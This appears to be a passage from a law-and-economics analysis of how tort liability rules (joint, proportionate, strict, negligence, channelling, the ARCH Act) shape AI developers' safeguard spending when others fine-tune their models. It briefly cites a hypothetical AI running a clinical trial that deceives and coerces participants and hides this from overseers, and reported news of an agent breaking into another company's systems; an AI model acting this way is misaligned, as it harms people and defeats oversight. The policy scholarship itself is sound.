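Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found the same problem in teams whose members share what they produce, and calls it free riding. Border (2004) fills in the proof in a set of lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose every member is working at the best level of effort, and one slackens slightly to save himself a dollar's worth of effort. The team's output then also falls by about a dollar. Nobody can see who slackened, so a pay scheme that deters everyone has to take at least a dollar from each member, or five dollars from a team of five. But if the members divide exactly what they produce, their total pay falls by only about one dollar, so no way of dividing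 the output can get the best effort from all of them.

The developer and the modifier would each take full account of a $100 million accident only if a court charged each of them $100 million. Joint liability doesn't do this, because the victim can collect her loss only once, and contribution then splits it between the two.

Holmstrom proposes bringing in an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments to members don't have to equal what the team produces. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing if it misses, and the surplus is thrown away. A liability rule could do something similar by having the state collect the second $100 million as a fine. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a related proposal by Miceli and Segerson, under which each polluter pays for the additional damage its own waste causes. In their landfill example, where each extra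 unit of waste does more damage than the last, the polluters would together pay more than the victim lost.

The shortfall is easiest to see when the modifier's care also affects the harm. Suppose the software firm can test its modified model for $1 million, and that testing and repair remove 36% of the remaining expected harm. Expected harm is then $16/(1 + s) million. The lowest total cost is $8 million, made up of the test, $3 million of safeguards and $4 million of expected harm. If strict liability assigns 36% of the harm to the developer and 64% to the firm, the firm tests because testing saves it more than $1 million. But the developer spends only $1.4 million on safeguards, and the total cost rises to about $9.1 million.

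### Negligence and the share at which complying pays

Now suppose the modifier can't reduce the harm, and the developer is liable only if it spends less than the $4 million courts require. A developer that complies spends $4 million and pays no damages. If its share is 36%, the cheapest way to fall short is to spend $2 million and expect to pay $3 million in damages, for a total of $5 million, so it complies. If its share is 16%, it could spend $1 million and expect to pay $2 million in damages, for a total of $3 million, so it ignores the standard.

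When a developer's share is above 25%, the threat of negligence liability makes it spend the full $4 million, even if it would have spent only $2 million or $3 million under strict liability. Joint liability then adds nothing. Below 25%, joint liability can determine whether the developer complies, provided the modifier has no money. A developer with a 16% share would comply if it had to cover the whole loss, because falling short would cost it at least $9 million. Juries are most likely to assign shares that small when the modifier removed the safeguards on purpose.

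These sums assume that a negligent developer pays its share of all the harm. In Kornhauser and Revesz's main model, it pays its share of only the harm that proper care would have prevented. Even with proper care, $5 million of expected harm would remain in the example. A developer with a 36% share that spent $2 million would pay 36% of the other $3.3 million, or $1.2 million. Its total cost would be $3.2 million, low enough that it would no longer comply. Under this measure of damages, any share below 100% is too small to secure compliance.

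Kornhauser and Revesz find that under negligence, joint liability leads both firms to take proper care, while separate liability leads to too little. They explain that under separate liability a careful firm's share of the damage goes unpaid, so the careless firm pays only a fraction. That fits their landfill example, where shares depend on how much each firm dumped. It fits AI less well when the modifier was careful, because a jury dividing fault wouldn't normally assign any to a firm that had done nothing wrong. In their original article, *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), they concluded that several ways in which common-law courts divide damages were inefficient, and they wanted state legislatures to consider efficiency before limiting joint liability.

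In the earliest of these models, *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) argued more optimistically that negligence could lead every injurer to take proper care however courts split the damages, even if they allowed no contribution. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, gives a short proof that applies to the developer and the software firm.

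Suppose the court requires the developer to spend $3 million on safeguards and the firm to run its $1 million test. If the firm tests, a developer that spends less is the only negligent party and owes all the damages. Safeguards and damages together would cost it at least $7 million, so it spends the $3 million. If the developer complies, skipping the test would save the firm $1 million but expose it to $6.25 million in expected damages, so it tests.

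If the developer and the firm were both careless, at least one of them would be better off complying, however liability is split. Carelessness is the better choice for the developer only if it expects to pay less than $3 million in total, and for the firm only if it expects to pay less than $1 million. But a negligent pair pays for all the safeguards, testing and harm, which together cost at least $8 million.

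Negligence avoids Holmstrom's problem because the victim bears the loss when both injurers take the required care. Giving both companies in the garden-shop case the right incentive therefore means that the neighbour recovers nothing if they both took that care. The proof also assumes that both companies can pay. A firm with no assets has no reason to run the test, and the jury may then blame it for most of the accident.

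### Whether one party's care replaces the other's

In the example, the firm's test makes the developer's safeguard less valuable because it leaves less harm to prevent. Economists call such precautions substitutes. Other precautions are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful.

Golding writes P(x, y) for the chance of an accident when the two parties take care x and y. If courts split the damages in fixed percentages, a small increase in y changes the first party's best level of care at the rate

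−P_xy/P_xx

where P_xx measures how quickly the returns to x diminish and P_xy how y affects the usefulness of x. Since P_xx is positive, everything turns on the sign of P_xy. When P_xy is positive, one party's care replaces the other's, and when it is negative, one party's care encourages the other's.

When the two parties' precautions are substitutes, a jointly liable developer makes up for a modifier that has no money. The modifier skips the test, so the developer spends $4 million rather than $3 million. The total cost is $9 million, only $1 million more than the ideal. Under proportionate liability, the developer would spend $2 million and the total would be $10.3 million. The solvent firm in Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill example likewise dumps less than the ideal amount because its insolvent neighbour dumps too much.

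Suppose instead that the developer spends its money on a kit for testing modified models, which reduces the expected harm to 25/(1 + s) only if the modifier runs it. A penniless modifier has nothing to lose and won't run it. Under joint liability, the developer would then face the whole $25 million however much it spent on the kit, so it would spend nothing on it. It would have to look for protection that works without the modifier's help. Joint liability for the acts of penniless modifiers therefore favours safeguards inside the weights over documentation and testing tools, although the tools may do more good when honest firms use them.

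### When the modifier is a paying customer

A modifier who can pay damages can give the developer a reason to invest in safety even if the developer owes nothing. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies products such as guns and lawnmowers, which can injure people other than the buyer. In the paper's model, competing manufacturers choose how much to spend on safety, and consumers choose how carefully to use the product.

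If consumers can pay for all the harm they do, the best rule makes only them liable. They then use the product carefully and pay extra for a safer one because it reduces their liability. In the safeguard example, a software firm that bore the whole loss would expect to pay $25 million with an unprotected model and $5 million with one whose developer had spent $4 million on safeguards, so it would be willing to pay the extra $4 million for the protected model.

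Hay and Spier assume that buyers can see how safe a product is, but a firm choosing a base model usually can't. Someone who downloads free weights also pays no premium for safety. The argument is therefore more convincing for closed models that a developer sells to established companies, which can ask for test results and negotiate.

When consumers can't pay for the harm they cause, they prefer cheap and dangerous products, and manufacturers supply them. Hay and Spier show that, if all consumers are alike, the best strict liability rule is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the consumer pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. If the modifier has nothing, the developer bears the whole loss under either this rule or joint liability. If the modifier is rich, the developer still pays its own 36% under joint liability but nothing under the residual rule.

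Residual liability can backfire when consumers differ. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99 each. The other 1% value it at $310.01 each but cause $300 of harm each. If only consumers are liable, and none of them can pay, the price is $10 and everybody buys. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, its average cost per unit rises to $13, a cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave. The price then rises to $310. The dangerous buyers still buy, so the harm continues, while each harmless buyer loses a benefit worth $2.99.

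A fine-tuning service could have this problem if people with bad intentions would pay more for a modified model than garden shops would. Hay and Spier find that residual liability works better when dangerous customers are more sensitive to price than others, because a price rise then drives them away first.

A second problem arises when manufacturers can't tell which customers could pay damages. Solvent customers don't want to pay a price that includes other people's future damages, so manufacturers attract them with a product so safe that customers who will never pay damages don't find it worth the price. As a result, solvent customers buy more safety than they need. Hay and Spier conclude that the residual rule is better if enough customers are insolvent, and that holding only customers liable is better otherwise.

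The paper's model has only one kind of supplier. The paper leaves open how far responsibility should extend when several products contribute to a disaster, such as whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, fuel and rented truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing should all have been held responsible. The same question arises for a chain of base models, fine-tunes and applications.

### When courts ask for too much or too little

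The analysis so far assumes that courts know $4 million is the right amount. Courts could easily be wrong, since even the technology's developers don't know the right amount. Mistakes have different effects under the two rules. The table assumes that the modifier has no money, the developer has a 36% share, and a negligent developer pays for all the harm within its liability. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

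| Spending the court requires | Jointly liable developer spends | Proportionately liable developer spends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |

If courts require too little spending, the developer spends exactly that much, since spending more would save it nothing. If they require $6 million, the jointly liable developer overspends to avoid a $9 million bill. The proportionately liable developer doesn't comply, because falling short costs it only $5 million, and it spends half of what it would have spent under a correct standard. If courts require $10 million, even the jointly liable developer finds compliance too expensive and spends the right amount instead, as it would under strict liability. A court that wanted to be tough on developers could thus weaken safeguards in a state with proportionate liability while strengthening them, perhaps too much, in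 one with joint liability.

Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, consider cases where courts may set the wrong standard and injurers may be insolvent. They argue that damages should then equal the harm multiplied by the probability that the injurer's negligence caused it. They call this proportional liability, but they don't mean dividing a loss among several parties.

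In the example, suppose a developer bears all the damages and faces the excessive $6 million standard. If it spends $4 million, $5 million of expected harm remains. About $3.6 million of that harm would have remained even at the standard, so the developer would owe only the other $1.4 million. Its total cost would be $5.4 million, less than the $6 million needed to meet the standard, so it would ignore the standard and spend the right amount. If it bore only 36% of the damages, however, the same measure of damages would encourage it to underspend, as it did when courts set the standard correctly.

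Courts can also misjudge what a party did. In Golding's model, the court sees each party's care with a random error, so it sometimes finds a careful party negligent. Landes and Posner said that such complications wouldn't affect their main point about contribution. Golding shows that this is true only if the injurers know no more than the court does. In that case, the court can usually adjust the standard so that everyone takes the right amount of care, provided its errors aren't too large.

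When injurers know more than the court, letting them claim contribution from each other can work better than leaving the whole loss with whichever one the victim collects from, because the court can then adjust each injurer's share of the damages as well as the standard of care. AI developers know far more about their safeguards than judges do, so a right of contribution that depends on how careful each party was may improve developers' incentives, as long as the other parties can pay their shares.

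### When few victims sue

Unreported accidents reduce the developer's incentive just as a smaller share of the loss does. If only 36% of victims recover their damages, a strictly liable developer that would otherwise pay for all the harm spends $2 million instead of $4 million. If its share is 64% and a quarter of victims recover, it expects to pay for 16% of the harm and spends $1 million.

The rate is probably low. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Harm spread thinly over many people in several jurisdictions is also hard to litigate, even when the cause is known. Some damage, such as election interference, is hard to translate into injuries that a court can compensate.

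Under negligence, the developer's spending holds steady as fewer victims recover damages, then drops suddenly. A jointly liable developer whose modifier cannot pay spends the required $4 million until the share of victims who recover falls to 25%. At 24%, ignoring the standard is cheaper, and spending drops to about $1.4 million. A proportionately liable developer with a 36% share stops meeting the standard once the recovery rate falls below about 69%. Joint liability therefore keeps the developer meeting the standard even when more victims fail to sue, which matters for open-weight models because a victim may struggle even to identify the original model.

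Joint liability may also bring more lawsuits. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, notes that it generally raises the expected value of a claim and never lowers it. A lawyer who would turn down a case against an unknown modifier and a developer with a 16% share might take it if the developer could owe the full amount.

### When the developer can't pay either

The cost of an accident can exceed the developer's assets as well as the modifier's. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers an injurer with $30,000 in assets. The injurer treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because it loses $30,000 either way.

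A developer with $36 million facing the $100 million accident therefore acts as though it had a 36% share. Under strict liability it spends $2 million, even if it is the only party responsible. Under negligence it spends the required $4 million, as it would with any assets above $25 million. Shavell proves more generally that an injurer starts taking proper care under negligence when its assets are still smaller than the loss, and that strict liability would produce too little care at that level of assets. Taking proper care removes all of an injurer's liability under negligence, but under strict liability it only reduces the chance of a liability that would bankrupt the injurer.

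*On the Judgment Proof Problem* disputes how far this advantage goes. Shavell treats care as effort, which doesn't use up the injurer's money. If care costs money instead, the later paper finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence does. One explanation is that when a developer expects an accident to bankrupt it, any money it spends on safeguards is money the victim would otherwise have taken. Safety research costs a lot of money, so it is unsettled which rule leads AI developers close to insolvency to take more care.

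Limited assets also affect which risks a company takes on. Shavell mentions an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A small laboratory deciding whether to publish a powerful model is in a similar position.

Joint liability doesn't increase what the developer pays once the developer's own share of the loss exceeds its assets. If the loss is $1 billion and the developer's share is 36%, or $360 million, but it has only $300 million in assets, it pays $300 million under both rules.

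Joint liability can even make things worse, as Kornhauser and Revesz found in their work on insolvency. Suppose liability is strict, the modifier has no money, and the developer's share is 36%. An accident has a fixed 10% chance of happening, and it causes $250 million in harm if the developer spends nothing on safeguards, or $250 million divided by (1 + s) if it spends s. The expected harm is still $25 million divided by (1 + s).

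| Developer's assets | Spending under joint liability | Spending under proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $50m | $0 | $0 |
| $50m to $90m | $0 | $2m |
| More than $90m | $4m | $2m |

Under joint liability, a developer with $70 million would spend nothing on safeguards. Spending $4 million would reduce the harm from an accident to $50 million, for a total expected cost of $9 million. Doing nothing carries a 10% chance of losing all $70 million, an expected cost of only $7 million. Under proportionate liability, the developer can spend $2 million and owe $30 million if the accident happens. The total expected cost is then $5 million, so it buys the safeguard.

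Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one party's insolvency leads another to behave as though it were insolvent too. They found that neither rule was always better when money was limited. The effect disappears in this example if safeguards change only the chance of an accident, not its size. The developer then loses the same amount whenever an accident happens, and a larger bill never makes it spend less. Tamper resistance probably affects both chance and size, since it may prevent an attack altogether or limit how many people can carry one out.

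The domino effect matters to the largest AI companies only in a catastrophe, but a single serious accident might be enough to make it matter to start-ups and university laboratories that publish model weights.

### Damages for disasters that didn't happen

No compensation rule can make a company pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts could add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, whenever an accident suggests that the same conduct could have caused something far worse.

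His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

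In the safeguard example, suppose each $100 million accident reveals a 0.03% chance that the same failure would have caused a trillion-dollar disaster. That adds $300 million to the damages for every accident. With no safeguards, expected damages rise from $25 million to $100 million, and a developer that bears all of them spends $9 million on safeguards rather than $4 million.

Weil concedes that the law would have to change. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove. Courts also dislike awards many times the victim's loss, and the punitive award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, adds that courts have never based such awards on injuries that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change, and legislatures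 could announce the rule before the first accident.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, whose article prompted Weil's, give liability a smaller role. They argue that liability can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harm that would cost more than the company is worth, and that court decisions may come too slowly. They would rely mainly on regulation, with liability filling the gaps.

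Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and before anything has gone wrong, while a jury will have seen how a particular system failed. He also argues that regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but bad at getting companies to discover new ones, and that strict liability would reward such discoveries. This second argument suits tamper resistance, since there is no established method for a regulator to require. The first is less persuasive, because a regulator can demand a test without putting an exact figure on the danger, but Weil's damages depend on that figure. If the jury in the clinical trial had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive award would have been $200 million rather than $2 billion.

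Readers of Weil's summary also warned that companies might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agreed, and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

That condition could be hard to meet with modified models. Most everyday accidents may come from careless fine-tuning, as in the garden-shop case, while a catastrophe is more likely to begin with someone removing the safeguards on purpose. A developer could make its refusals robust enough to survive fine-tuning on harmless data, and so avoid most of the accidents that might lead to punitive damages, yet remain as exposed as before to a determined attacker. A court applying Weil's condition strictly would award little for a garden-shop accident, and would have to wait for a deliberate attack that failed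 or did limited damage before awarding more.

Some dangers may give no warning. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses, and suggests requiring them to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. An insurer might worry about risks that an optimistic developer ignores.

One reader suggested that joint-and-several liability would solve the problem of very large losses. Weil answered that it would raise the most that victims could recover by less than a factor of ten, and would achieve nothing if the courts had stopped working. When the other liable party is a modifier with no money, it doesn't raise that limit at all, because victims can collect only from the developer.

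Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a different rule, modelled on nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable to the victims, its liability would be capped, and it would have to insure against that liability. Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public bears any loss above the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers or their insurers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

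## Enterprise liability and placing the whole loss upstream

Trout's nuclear model would make one company liable to victims and free everyone else from liability. Supporters of such rules often appeal to enterprise liability, but lawyers use that term in several ways. It can mean a theory about which costs a business should bear, a way to hold other companies in the same corporate group liable, or joint liability for a whole industry. Only the first of these gives a general reason to hold a developer liable for what a stranger did to its model.

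### The costs typical of a business

The theory of enterprise liability began with the workers' compensation laws of the early twentieth century, which made employers pay for injuries at work even when they weren't at fault. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) summarises the legal scholar George Priest's history of how the theory spread to defective products. From the 1930s Fleming James argued that large companies could spread accident losses through insurance or higher prices, while most victims couldn't. Friedrich Kessler attacked the standard contracts that manufacturers used to escape responsibility. William Prosser turned these ideas into a rule of strict liability, which the American Law Institute approved in 1964. Prosser cited forty cases as evidence that courts were already moving towards such a rule, but Priest found that only three clearly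 showed this.

According to Priest, modern product law is based on the assumptions that manufacturers have far more control over safety than their customers, that they can add a small insurance charge to the price, and that society gains when they bear the losses. The first two fit a free open-weight model badly. The developer loses control when somebody downloads the weights, and it can't add an insurance charge to a model it gives away. It could charge the customers of its paid service more, but they would then be insuring copies they don't use.

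Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, defends the theory and reduces it to the propositions that an activity should bear the accident costs characteristic of it and that the people who profit from the activity should share those costs. One of his examples is Iowa City, which left its water mains in the ground until they burst because that was cheaper than inspecting and replacing them. A court made the city pay for the damage without finding it careless. The court didn't expect the city to dig up its pipes, but it thought the water customers, who benefited from the savings, should bear the loss instead of the owner of the damaged property.

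On this view, enterprise liability can therefore be fair even if it never leads to a better safeguard. But Keating's fairness argument, in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, depends on the enterprise being able to spread accident costs among those who benefit from the risk. A company selling access to a closed model can do that much more easily than one giving its weights away.

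Priest objected that enterprise liability has no natural limit. Keating, in *Products Liability as Enterprise Liability*, replies that it covers only an activity's characteristic risks. Fine-tuning removes a model's refusals so regularly that this looks like a characteristic risk of publishing weights. It is less clear that the developer should pay if a modifier uses its own secret data to teach the model a dangerous skill, because that risk may be characteristic of the modifier's activity instead.

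Enterprise liability would have changed the result in *Robinson*, the case of the hole in the safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, however foreseeable the hole was. Under enterprise liability, the factory's regular practice of cutting such holes would have been a reason to make the manufacturer pay.

American courts already apply the theory in some areas, such as an employer's liability for its employees, but someone who downloads a model isn't the developer's employee. The rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting is more promising. It imposes strict liability because reasonable care can't remove the danger. Porcaro (2026) argues for extending that rule to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He was responding to news that OpenAI's own agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI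 took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Courts might find it easier to apply the rule to that case than to a model that a stranger had altered.

### Corporate groups and whole industries

In company law, enterprise liability means treating a group of related companies as one business. Normally each company owes only its own debts, so a developer could release a risky model through a subsidiary with little money. If a court treats the group as a single enterprise, the victim can also collect from the parent or sister companies, which gives the parent a reason to care what its subsidiary releases. Enterprise liability increases the money available to pay the developer's debts, but it doesn't make the developer responsible for a stranger who modifies the model, because the stranger isn't part of the group.

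Industry-wide liability comes from a case about blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite. Between 1955 and 1959, thirteen children in ten American states were hurt in twelve accidents with caps that carried no warning. The explosions often destroyed the markings that identified the manufacturer. The children sued six manufacturers, which made up almost the whole American industry, and their trade association. They alleged that the companies knew of between 86 and 137 such accidents a year, had considered labelling each cap, and had jointly decided against it.

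In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc*, Weinstein (1972) refused to dismiss the claim, a preliminary ruling that only let the case continue. He held that the whole industry could be jointly liable if the children proved that its members were jointly aware of the risk and able to reduce it, and that one of the companies sued probably made each blasting cap. He thought such liability might be fair for five or ten producers but "manifestly unreasonable" for thousands of small ones.

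Few enough companies train the most advanced models for this reasoning to apply to them, but too many people publish modified versions for it to apply to that group. Suppose the leading developers had agreed through a trade body not to test whether refusals survive fine-tuning. A victim who couldn't tell whose model had injured her might then sue them all, and each could owe the full loss, rather than just the portion it would owe under market-share liability. Her case would be harder if each developer had chosen its safeguards independently. Developers' lawyers might therefore advise against sharing accident data, although Weinstein insisted that liability wouldn't be a "punishment" for setting up industry-wide institutions.

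### How nuclear law names one payer

A legislature can avoid disputes over who was responsible by naming the payer in advance and exempting the other parties from liability. Lawyers call this channelling, and almost every country with nuclear liability law uses it. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* explains that the plant's operator pays, while suppliers, transporters, subcontractors and consultants don't, whatever they contributed to the accident.

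The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* distinguishes two versions of channelling. Under legal channelling, victims can sue only the operator, even if a supplier was at fault. Under economic channelling, which the United States uses, victims can also sue other parties, but the reactor owners' insurance and an industry fund cover the damages.

The American system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes who would pay after an accident at a large commercial reactor:

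| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the site where the accident happened |
| From there to about $16.3 billion | The owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal amounts per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides, and the Act names no source of money |

The owners contribute to the second layer only after an accident. Each reactor's contribution is at most $158 million, plus a possible 5% surcharge. No more than $24.7 million falls due in any year, so paying in full would take more than six years. After a severe release, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

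No American accident has reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million in today's money. But the Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the American limit for a similar accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters answer that victims have an assured source of money and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the cap also helped attract private investment.

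Channelling makes it clear who has to pay, but the party that could have prevented the accident may bear little of the cost. In the second layer, owners owe the same amount for each reactor, whether or not it caused the accident. A careless owner with one reactor would pay only a little over 1% of that layer, though it would also lose its reactor and has to satisfy a safety regulator. If five AI developers shared every loss equally, each would bear 20%, and the developer in the earlier safeguard example would spend about $1.2 million on tamper resistance instead of $4 million.

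A proposal in Lawfare would keep more of the pressure on the company at fault. The developer responsible for the harm would pay as much as it could, and the other frontier AI companies would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond that. A careless company would lose its own money first, and its rivals would have a reason to watch what it released.

### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, or ARCH Act, also places liability on one group of companies, but has no cap. Besides disasters that kill 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, it covers substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act totals deaths and injuries over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The neighbour in the garden-shop case couldn't use the Act on her own, but 500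 serious poisonings in a year might qualify.

Under the Act, a frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and controls a model capable of causing such a catastrophe. The Act declares the development and release of these models abnormally dangerous. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

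If one frontier company trained a model and another fine-tuned it, victims could recover their full damages from either, and the company that paid could claim a contribution from the other. The exemption for independent modifiers and deployers also covers hosting companies, data suppliers and businesses that build the model into their own products.

The exemption does not cover companies under common control with the developer. A parent company that managed a subsidiary's training or release decisions day to day would itself count as a developer, so it couldn't avoid liability by publishing the weights in the subsidiary's name. A passive investor would not be liable. A parent that left all these decisions to the subsidiary might also avoid liability, which would give it a reason to stay out of them.

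The five years of liability for an open-weight model and its derivatives start when the developer releases the original. If someone published a dangerous derivative four years later, the developer would face this liability for only one more year.

It is unclear whether the developer's liability would end after five years. Another provision makes frontier developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" caused by a frontier model, with no time limit, and the Act counts the maker of a base model among those responsible for its derivatives. A victim harmed in the sixth year could rely on that provision. The developer would reply that the five-year rule was pointless unless it limited the broader provision. If the victim were right, the developer would have to consider attacks on its safeguards many years after release.

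The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that smaller companies have little ability to test or fix the underlying model, and that strict liability would push developers to make models safe before release. The first point is too broad, since the garden-shop firm could have found its problem by asking the modified model some dangerous questions. The second point is sound for losses the developer can pay. But unlike nuclear law, the Act doesn't require insurance or create a shared fund, so a developer facing losses far above its assets would still ignore the excess.

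### Arnold's proposal to the Senate

Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project suggested in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that Congress consider making developers strictly liable when someone maliciously uses dangerous weights that were stolen or openly released, or else create a duty to keep such weights secure.

The strict-liability option doesn't require a catastrophe, so it could cover a single poisoning. But it would cover only malicious use, which excludes the garden-shop accident. The ARCH Act covers both accidents and attacks, but only catastrophic ones.

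If a duty to secure weights applied only to theft, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights, because nobody can steal what is already public. Arnold recognised this perverse incentive, and also that open release is a major source of innovation. Congress could limit strict liability to the largest developers, or let developers apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met set conditions.

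A safe harbour would work much like a negligence standard, so developers would spend too little if its conditions were too easy to meet. They would at least know in advance what they had to do. Arnold also proposed a direct duty to build safeguards that people can't easily remove, with an agency updating the requirements. The agency would have as much difficulty as a court in finding a standard for refusals.

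### When somebody else could have prevented the harm

Full upstream liability gives the developer the strongest financial reason to improve its safeguards, because it saves the full cost of any harm it prevents. The developer also pays for accidents that no safeguard could prevent. Keating cites a 1990 opinion in which Richard Posner, then a federal judge, explained that strict liability can lead a business to move, change or reduce an activity when more care wouldn't help. For an AI developer, that could mean keeping its model's weights private.

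A larger difficulty is that exempt parties lose a reason to be careful. Keating discusses a 1968 case in which a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship in a drydock, turned wheels controlling the valves that flooded the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and both the ship and the drydock partly sank. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents. The drydock's owner could have put locks on the valves, as most modern drydocks did, and might be more likely to do so if it bore the loss. Friendly held the government liable anyway, because he considered the accident characteristic of its activity.

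In the garden-shop case, the software firm's test is the equivalent of the lock. In the earlier calculations, the firm could spend $1 million on testing and repairs to remove 36% of the remaining expected harm. The table below adds a better test, which costs the same but removes 64%. It assumes that liability is strict and that both companies can pay. The figures are total costs in millions of dollars, including safeguards, testing and expected harm.

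| Who bears the loss | Test removes 36% | Test removes 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible total | 8 | 6 |
| Developer 36%, firm 64% | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Developer 100%, firm exempt | 9 | 9 |
| Developer 100%, but it can recover from a firm that skips the test | 8 | 6 |

If the firm is exempt, it skips the test. The developer then spends $4 million on safeguards and expects to pay $5 million in damages. If only the weaker test is available, this outcome is about as good as splitting the loss. If the better test is available, exempting the firm costs $2.2 million more than splitting the loss.

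The last row describes recourse, in which the developer pays the victim and then recovers the cost of the additional harm from a firm that failed to take reasonable care. The firm runs the test because skipping it would cost more. The developer still bears all the remaining harm, so it also spends the right amount. Recourse works better than either an exemption or a fixed split, as long as a court can tell whether the firm should have tested its model.

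Recourse is useless against a modifier who has no money or can't be found. Exempting such a modifier from liability does little harm, since the threat of damages wouldn't have made them careful anyway. The objection to exempting everyone downstream is therefore strongest for established businesses, which can pay and could often prevent accidents cheaply.

The ARCH Act gives frontier developers little recourse against modifiers. It mentions contribution only from other frontier developers, and it voids contracts that require anyone else to cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. Victims would have little reason to sue a careless modifier under other laws if a rich developer already owed them the whole loss without proof of fault. The developer might try to recover from the modifier under ordinary state contribution rules, but a court could decide that the exemption prevents this.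 A clause allowing recovery from modifiers who removed safeguards on purpose, or recklessly skipped basic tests, would remove that uncertainty.

Keating gives another answer to the problem of lost care. When contracts connect the businesses in a chain, the one that bears the loss can decide which of them should take each precaution. Under the ARCH Act, the developer of a closed model could still require every fine-tuning customer to test its modified model, and cut off those that didn't. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such control over someone who downloads a copy.

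Downstream liability can also put pressure on the developer. Weinstein cites a California decision that made a car dealer strictly liable alongside Ford, partly because dealers can press manufacturers to make safer cars. A garden chain that faced liability might likewise insist on a base model whose refusals survive fine-tuning. That pressure adds little if the developer already expects to pay for all the harm. It matters more when the harm from a catastrophe could exceed the developer's assets, but the ARCH Act would remove it in those cases.

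## How contracts, prices and insurance move the cost

A court decides who pays the victim, but that party may not bear the cost in the end. A developer that expects to pay damages can raise its prices, require its customers to agree to cover its losses, or buy insurance. Sometimes the developer then builds the same safeguards it would have built under a different liability rule.

### When the legal rule makes no difference

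Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will agree on the same precautions whoever is legally liable. Economists usually credit Hamada (1976), in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*, with applying this argument to products. If customers understand a product's risks, its price adjusts to the liability rule, and its maker takes the same care whoever is liable.

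The earlier safeguard example can show why. Suppose the software firm buys its base model from one of several competing developers, and supplying the model costs $20 million before any spending on safeguards. Both companies can pay damages, and both know that $4 million of safeguards would cut the expected harm from $25 million to $5 million. In millions of dollars:

| Who the law makes pay | Price of the model | Firm's expected damages | Firm's total cost |
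|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Developer 36%, firm 64% | 25.8 | 3.2 | 29 |
| Developer | 29 | 0 | 29 |

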